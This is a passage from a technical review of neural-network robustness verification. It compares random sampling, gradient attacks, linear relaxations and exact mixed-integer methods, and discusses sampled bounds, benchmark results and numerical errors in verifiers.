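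The PT-LiRPA paper includes one comparison with exact answers. For a single image and the smallest network in the table, an exact solver found the true range of each of the ten output scores. PT-LiRPA's bounds contained all ten ranges. On average they extended 0.19 beyond the true limits, compared with 0.45 for α-CROWN, a stronger version of CROWN. This is a good result, but a test on one image cannot show how often the method fails.

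Marzari and colleagues also added sampled ranges to α,β-CROWN and ran it on four benchmarks from VNN-COMP.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN: robust / not robust / undecided | With PT-LiRPA | Total time, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft), one property | 42 / 3 / 0 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 26 s, 16 s |
| TllVerifyBench | 15 / 17 / 0 | 15 / 17 / 0 | 90 s, 92 s |
| CIFAR bias field | 69 / 1 / 2 | 71 / 1 / 0 | 1,554 s, 409 s |
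| TinyImageNet | 15 / 3 / 6 | 21 / 3 / 0 | 1,430 s, 426 s |

The method declared robust all eight instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided. It may be right, but α,β-CROWN's results can't confirm it. The two methods' totals match on the other 165 instances, including 24 with counterexamples. Those 24 are a weak test of the sampled ranges, because the attack runs first and may have found most of the counterexamples before the ranges were used. SoundnessBench would be a better test, since long attacks fail to find its planted counterexamples.

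Marzari and colleagues chose the sample size by increasing it on the bias field benchmark, which has 16 inputs, until the ranges stopped changing. The average change between 300,000 and 350,000 samples was below 0.001. Stable ranges can still be inaccurate, as the linear example with 3,072 inputs showed.

They call the extra computation negligible, at 0.004 seconds per round of sampling for the five-layer CIFAR-10 network. That seems too low. Running this network on 350,000 inputs takes about 16 trillion operations, or roughly 0.4 seconds at the graphics card's top speed in single precision. Over the 120 rounds they report, that would be about 50 seconds, which is close to the increase in total time from 26 to 82 seconds. They attribute that increase to certifying larger perturbations. A tighter bound would be worth even 50 extra seconds, if the bound is valid.

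### Sampling as a guide

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, had already used sampled ranges in a way that cannot produce a false proof. Their tool handles S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, which also have to be placed between two lines. It computes both a guaranteed range and a sampled range for each neuron. The sampled range suggests where a line should touch the curve, and the tool accepts the suggestion only if the line stays on the correct side of the curve over the whole guaranteed range. Otherwise it uses a fallback line. (Some of the printed formulas draw the fallback through a sampled endpoint, which would be unsound. This is probably a misprint, because the mirror-image case uses the guaranteed one.)

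Suppose a sigmoid's guaranteed input range is [0, 4], the sampled range is [0.5, 2], and the true maximum is 2.2. The sigmoid is concave over the whole guaranteed range, so any tangent there is a valid upper bound. At 2.2, the tangent taken at 2, the sampled maximum, is only 0.002 above the curve, while the tangent taken at 4 is 0.05 above it. If the samples were badly wrong and the true maximum was 4, the tangent taken at 2 would still be valid but loose, at 0.11 above the curve there.

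Wu and colleagues tested DualApp on 84 networks, using 1,000 samples per image. More samples brought almost no improvement. Their headline result is a certified radius of 0.141, 71% larger than a competing tool's 0.082, but another tool reached 0.146 on the same network. DualApp was also slower, taking 37 seconds on that network compared with about 13 for the other tools. On the other 16 sigmoid networks in the main comparison, its gain over the best competing tool was below 5% on all but one, where it was 19%.

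These gains are much smaller than PT-LiRPA's. Marzari and colleagues object that methods of this kind may inherit the limitations of formal verification, and they do, because DualApp still has to allow for everything in the guaranteed range. PT-LiRPA gets its larger radii by dropping that requirement. DualApp uses samples only to guide its choice of lines, so missing a rare value makes the bound looser. PT-LiRPA uses the sampled range as a premise of the proof, so the same miss can lead it to report "verified" when a counterexample exists, and the output doesn't show the error.

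A verifier could also use PT-LiRPA's sampled ranges to choose the slope α of the lower line αz, which is valid for every α from 0 to 1, or to decide which ReLU to split next. It would then compute the final bound from guaranteed ranges. The radii would probably be smaller than those in the table, but each would be a certificate.

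## Attacks and exact solvers on the same problem

PT-LiRPA, like many verifiers, runs a gradient attack before it tries to prove anything, and it splits the problem into parts when its bound is too loose. Attacks and exact solvers both look for the number that random sampling estimates, the true minimum margin M*. A network with one input, small enough to solve by hand, shows how they differ. Let x₀ = 0 and let the margin be

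μ(x) = −0.05 − 0.5x + ReLU(x + 0.5) − 3.5 · ReLU(x − 0.7).

As x increases, the margin falls to 0.2 at x = −0.5, rises to 0.8 at x = 0.7, then drops steeply and reaches zero at about x = 0.967. The network is therefore robust at ε = 0.95 but not at ε = 1.

| Method | Result at ε = 0.95 | Result at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 uniform samples (median M̂) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient attack from x₀ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
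| Linear relaxation | −0.007 | −0.10 |
| Exact method (M*) | 0.05 | −0.10 |

### Following the gradient

Projected gradient descent, introduced in the first section, repeats one step:

x_new = clip( x − α · sign(∇μ(x)) ),

where α is the step size and "clip" returns any coordinate that has left the ball to its nearest allowed value. At x₀ = 0 the margin slopes upward to the right, so an attack with α = 0.1 moves left. After five steps it reaches −0.5, and from then on it hops back and forth around that point. More steps would not help, but a new start might. When ε = 1, 15% of random starting points lie to the right of the peak at 0.7, and from there the attack runs straight to the counterexample. Ten random starts find it about 80% of the time.

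A user can stop an attack at any moment, and the lowest margin found so far is still an upper bound on M*.

The result also depends on which quantity the attack optimizes. Many attacks raise the cross-entropy loss instead of lowering the margin, and the gradient of that loss shrinks roughly as e^(−margin). If all the scores in the example were 1,000 times as large, the margin at x₀ would be 450. In single-precision arithmetic, the computed gradient of the loss would then be exactly zero, although the gradient of the margin would still be usable. An attack on the loss would therefore never leave x₀.

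AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is meant to spare users these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the margin divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, a ratio that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack looks for the nearest misclassified point. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead changes random square patches of the image, keeping the changes that help. SoundnessBench showed that even this combination can miss counterexamples.

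### Writing the network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program consists of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, write out the standard encoding of a ReLU with input z and output y. Like an ordinary relaxation, it needs a range [l, u] that is guaranteed to contain z. Only when the range includes both signs does the neuron need a binary variable a:

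y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so the encoding describes the ReLU exactly. Loose ranges make the program slower to solve but don't change its answer.

In the example at ε = 1, both neurons are undecided, which gives four settings of the binary variables. With both neurons off, x is at most −0.5 and the lowest margin is 0.2. With only the first on, x lies between −0.5 and 0.7 and the lowest margin is also 0.2. With both on, x is at least 0.7 and the lowest margin is −0.1. The fourth setting is impossible because no input turns on the second neuron without the first. M* is therefore −0.1.

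With k undecided neurons, there can be 2ᵏ settings. Solvers such as Gurobi rule out most of them without trying each one, but the running time can still grow exponentially. If a solver runs out of time, it returns the lowest margin it has found and a proven lower bound, and M* lies between the two.

The same encoding can find the robustness radius by minimising the distance from x₀, subject to the condition that a rival class scores at least as high as the correct one. Troxell and colleagues used this for the exact-radius family in VeriStress-GT, solving one program for each rival class and taking the smallest distance as r*. The 31 instances have 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 units, with ε ranging from 0.5r* to 0.9999r*. In the hardest cases the network is robust, but a counterexample lies just 0.01% beyond the edge of the ball.

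An attack can make this exact search faster without affecting its answer. If an attack has found a counterexample at some distance, the nearest one cannot be farther away, so the solver can ignore everything beyond that distance. This narrows the neurons' ranges, so fewer neurons need binary variables. Zhu and colleagues built Agrify on this idea and compared it with MIPVerify, an exact tool that does not start from an attack. On a robustly trained digit classifier with 500 ReLUs, Agrify settled 98 images in 1,028 seconds, while MIPVerify took 36,495. On three other digit networks, Agrify was between 2.8 and 7.2 times as fast. The two tools found the same number of counterexamples on every network.

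By default, Agrify considers only the rival class with the second-highest score at x₀, so a different class may overtake the correct one elsewhere in the ball even when the verdict is "robust". As is usual for such tools, it also has difficulty with large networks. On a network with 1,024 ReLUs, it took about 250 seconds per image and left one image undecided.

### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound starts from a relaxation and splits the problem only where the relaxation is too loose. At ε = 0.95, the relaxation replaces the second neuron in the example by a straight line that lies above it. This gives a lower bound of −0.007 on the margin, at x = −0.5. The real margin at that point is 0.2, so the point is not a counterexample and the result is undecided.

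The program then treats the second neuron's two states as separate problems. When the neuron is off, the line is no longer needed, and the lower bound is 0.2. When it is on, x is between 0.7 and 0.95 and the first neuron must also be on, so the margin is exactly linear, with a minimum of 0.05. Both bounds are positive, so a single split proves the network robust.

At ε = 1, the program does not need to split. The relaxation has its minimum at x = 1, and running the network there gives a margin of −0.1. This point is a counterexample that the attack from x₀ missed.

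For larger networks, the program keeps a list of pieces. It discards each piece whose lower bound is positive and splits the others again, either by fixing another neuron or by cutting the range of an input. If the list becomes empty, the network is robust. If time runs out first, the lowest bound among the remaining pieces is still a valid lower bound on M*, and the lowest margin the program has evaluated is a valid upper bound. Many verifiers report only "unknown" or "timeout" and omit both bounds.

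α,β-CROWN works this way. It computes its bounds on a graphics processor and, according to Ladner and colleagues, switches to a mixed-integer program for smaller networks. It won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2026.

### Measured gaps between attacks and exact answers

In 2017, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill used an exact verifier to find provably smallest harmful perturbations for a small digit classifier, which gave them a standard for judging attacks. They also showed that adversarial training had increased the distance to the nearest counterexample by a factor of 4.2. Later attacks cannot overturn that result, because it does not depend on how good an attack is.

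The 2019 version of *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* checked one network on every image in the MNIST test set at ε = 0.1. It found counterexamples for 4.38% of the images and proved the network robust on the rest. Across the networks in the study, the exact method found more counterexamples than a strong gradient attack.

A verifier that only returns yes or no can also be used to measure a radius, by binary search. If it proves robustness at 0.02 and finds a counterexample at 0.04, the next test is at 0.03, and each result halves the remaining interval. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, did this for many images on each of 12 MNIST networks. They ran several tests at once and stopped those that another result had made unnecessary. On 11 of the networks the radii followed a log-normal distribution,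 in which most values are fairly small and a few are much larger. The percentage of images that are robust at one ε does not show this spread.

The search can narrow the interval around the radius only when the verifier finishes a test, so timeouts leave the interval wide. For many of the networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs or on traffic signs, verification took so much computation that Bosman and colleagues could not get reliable distributions. Exact comparisons with attacks are therefore available mainly for small networks.

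For larger networks or slower verifiers, researchers can still compare the share of images that an attack breaks with the share that a relaxation certifies. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) report both in *Cascading Robustness Verification* for a digit classifier with 500 hidden units. They first tried a fast linear relaxation, then a slower semidefinite one on the remaining images. A semidefinite relaxation is usually tighter because it also limits products of pairs of variables. The last column below gives the share of images that the attack did not break and neither relaxation certified.

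| ε | Linear | Semidefinite | Either | Broken by attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 58% | 6% |

At ε = 0.15 no image is undecided, so projected gradient descent must have found an adversarial example for every image on which the network was not robust. With the linear relaxation alone, 70% of the images would have been undecided, and a reader might have blamed the attack when the relaxation was entirely responsible. At ε = 0.25, 6% of the images are undecided, so the share of robust images is between 36% and 42%. All the percentages are even, which suggests that the test used 50 images, three of them undecided at ε = 0.25.

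The semidefinite relaxation should in principle be the stronger of the two, but at ε = 0.25 the methods certified 14% and 22% of images separately and 36% between them, so no image was certified by both. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge. It also took about five and a half hours per image at ε = 0.10. An exact solver might have been faster. Agrify took about ten seconds per image, although at a smaller ε of 0.059, on a network of the same size that was also trained with a semidefinite method.

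Maleki and colleagues also give results for a second network, but these need checking. The semidefinite relaxation's figures are identical for both networks at all four sizes, including running times to the hundredth of a minute. That is very unlikely for two networks trained in different ways.

A gap measured on one network may not hold for another, even one with the same design and accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random training seeds. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified 54.3% of the test images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of that variation may reflect how hard the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are, because each run had a five-minute limit.

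The results of VNN-COMP 2026 suggest that an attack alone can settle many benchmark problems. SuperSimple, the entrant that only runs a gradient attack, came ninth of 13, ahead of the verifiers ACT and nnenum. SobolBox, which starts from evenly spread samples, came twelfth. The ranking is a rough guide, because teams entered different numbers of benchmarks and an attack earns points only on instances that have counterexamples.

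None of these studies reports all three of the sampled minimum, an attack's minimum and the exact minimum for the same instances. Webb and colleagues come closest, comparing plain sampling with exact answers on the collision network with six inputs, but they give no margins from a gradient attack. VeriStress-GT's exact-radius instances would suit a full comparison, since they are small enough for an exact solver and already come with a value of M̂.

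### Where plain sampling still helps

Some verifiers begin with random samples because they are quick to try. *PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) draws uniform samples from the allowed inputs and stops if one is a counterexample. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier NNV does the same with a fixed number of samples before it attempts a proof. Sampling needs no gradients, and it is convenient when the allowed inputs form a more complicated shape than a box, because an attack would have to project its point back into the shape after every step.

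It is unclear how much this first search contributes, because Khedr and colleagues did not test their verifier with the sampling removed. They did test changes to the objective that guides its relaxation and to the order in which it splits neurons. Their test networks have 784 inputs, and the linear example suggests that uniform samples would find few of the harder counterexamples with that many inputs.

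Random samples are more useful for exposing a faulty attack. A good attack should find a margin at least as low as random sampling does with similar effort. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists it as a warning sign if sampling 100,000 or more random points finds a counterexample when a gradient attack finds none. The attack may have failed because the gradient carries no information, as with Goodfellow's staircase, or because it reached a local minimum. In the one-input example at ε = 1, the median of 20 samples is 0.10 and the attack from x₀ reports 0.20, which is reason enough to restart the attack. An attack that beats random sampling may still be far from M*.

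Samples can also expose a faulty verifier. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that every neuron's value lies within the range the verifier computed for it. A single value outside its range proves that the range is wrong. This test can catch errors that comparing verdicts would miss, because a wrong range does not always lead to a wrong verdict.

### Errors in exact methods

An exact method is exact in theory, but its implementation rounds numbers and may contain bugs. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on their 225 robust instances, where any reported counterexample should be false.

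| Verifier | Proved robust | False counterexamples | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Marabou was wrong in 5 of the 127 cases where it gave a definite answer, or about 4%. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances, and they produced some of them by setting ε to 0.999 of the exact radius. In the one-input example, the radius is 0.9667, and at 0.9999 of that distance the lowest margin in the ball is only 0.0003. A rounding error of that size in the scores would make a robust network appear to have a counterexample.

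Mixed-integer solvers have their own tolerance. By default, Gurobi accepts a binary variable that is within 0.00001 of a whole number. If a neuron's upper limit u is 10,000, the condition y ≤ u · a lets the neuron output as much as 0.1 when it should be off. The solver may therefore report a counterexample that the real network classifies correctly. Tighter ranges reduce both this error and the running time.

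The labels have the same weakness, because a mixed-integer solver also computed the exact radii. Gurobi normally stops once its best solution is within 0.01% of the proven bound. If Troxell and colleagues used that setting, r* could be too large by 0.01%. An instance at 0.9999 of r* is only 0.01% below r*, so a counterexample reported there might be real. At 0.999 of r* the gap is ten times as large, so the solver's tolerance is much less likely to explain a reported counterexample.

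A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it. Zhu and colleagues did this for Venus, another exact verifier, and found that the network classified some of Venus's counterexamples correctly. They attribute these errors to floating-point rounding in the verifier's code.

A false proof is harder to detect. Instances that are all robust cannot reveal one, because "robust" is always the right answer. Troxell and colleagues therefore also built exact-radius instances with ε larger than r*, so that each is certain to contain a counterexample. One verifier, which they do not name, returned "robust" for some of these.

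The fault was in how the program combined its results for different rival classes. A network is robust only if no rival can overtake the correct class, but one routine returned only the result for the last rival it checked. If class 3 could win somewhere in the ball and class 9, checked last, could not, the verifier reported that the network was robust. The developers have corrected the routine so that it reports "not robust" if any rival can win and "robust" only if every rival has been ruled out. The error was unrelated to rounding, so greater numerical precision would not have prevented it.

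Other evidence suggests that numerical errors also occur outside these instances. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to provoke floating-point errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. They also note that the same verification can give different results on different hardware.

Verifiers can guard against rounding errors by slightly widening every computed range so that it still contains the true values. PyRAT is designed to keep its bounds valid despite rounding, and it reported no false counterexamples. The network being verified also rounds its numbers, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs on a particular computer. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 checked counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks, which makes the verdicts repeatable. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to the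 boundary could still change class under another version.

### The methods side by side

The costs and failures below are for one input and one perturbation ball.

| Method | Bound on M* | Cost | Typical failure | Meaning of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Upper | One run of the network per sample | Misses small failing regions, above all when there are many inputs | No sample failed; many independent samples also limit the share of the ball that fails |
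| Gradient attack | Upper, usually closer | One run and one gradient per step, repeated for each start | Stops at a local minimum or has no usable gradient | This search found no counterexample |
| Relaxation | Lower | From about two runs of the network to several hours | Gives a negative bound for a robust network | The network is robust, if the program is correct |
| Exact method | Upper and lower, which meet at M* or settle its sign | Can double with each undecided neuron | Runs out of time, or makes numerical errors near the boundary | The network is robust, if the program is correct |
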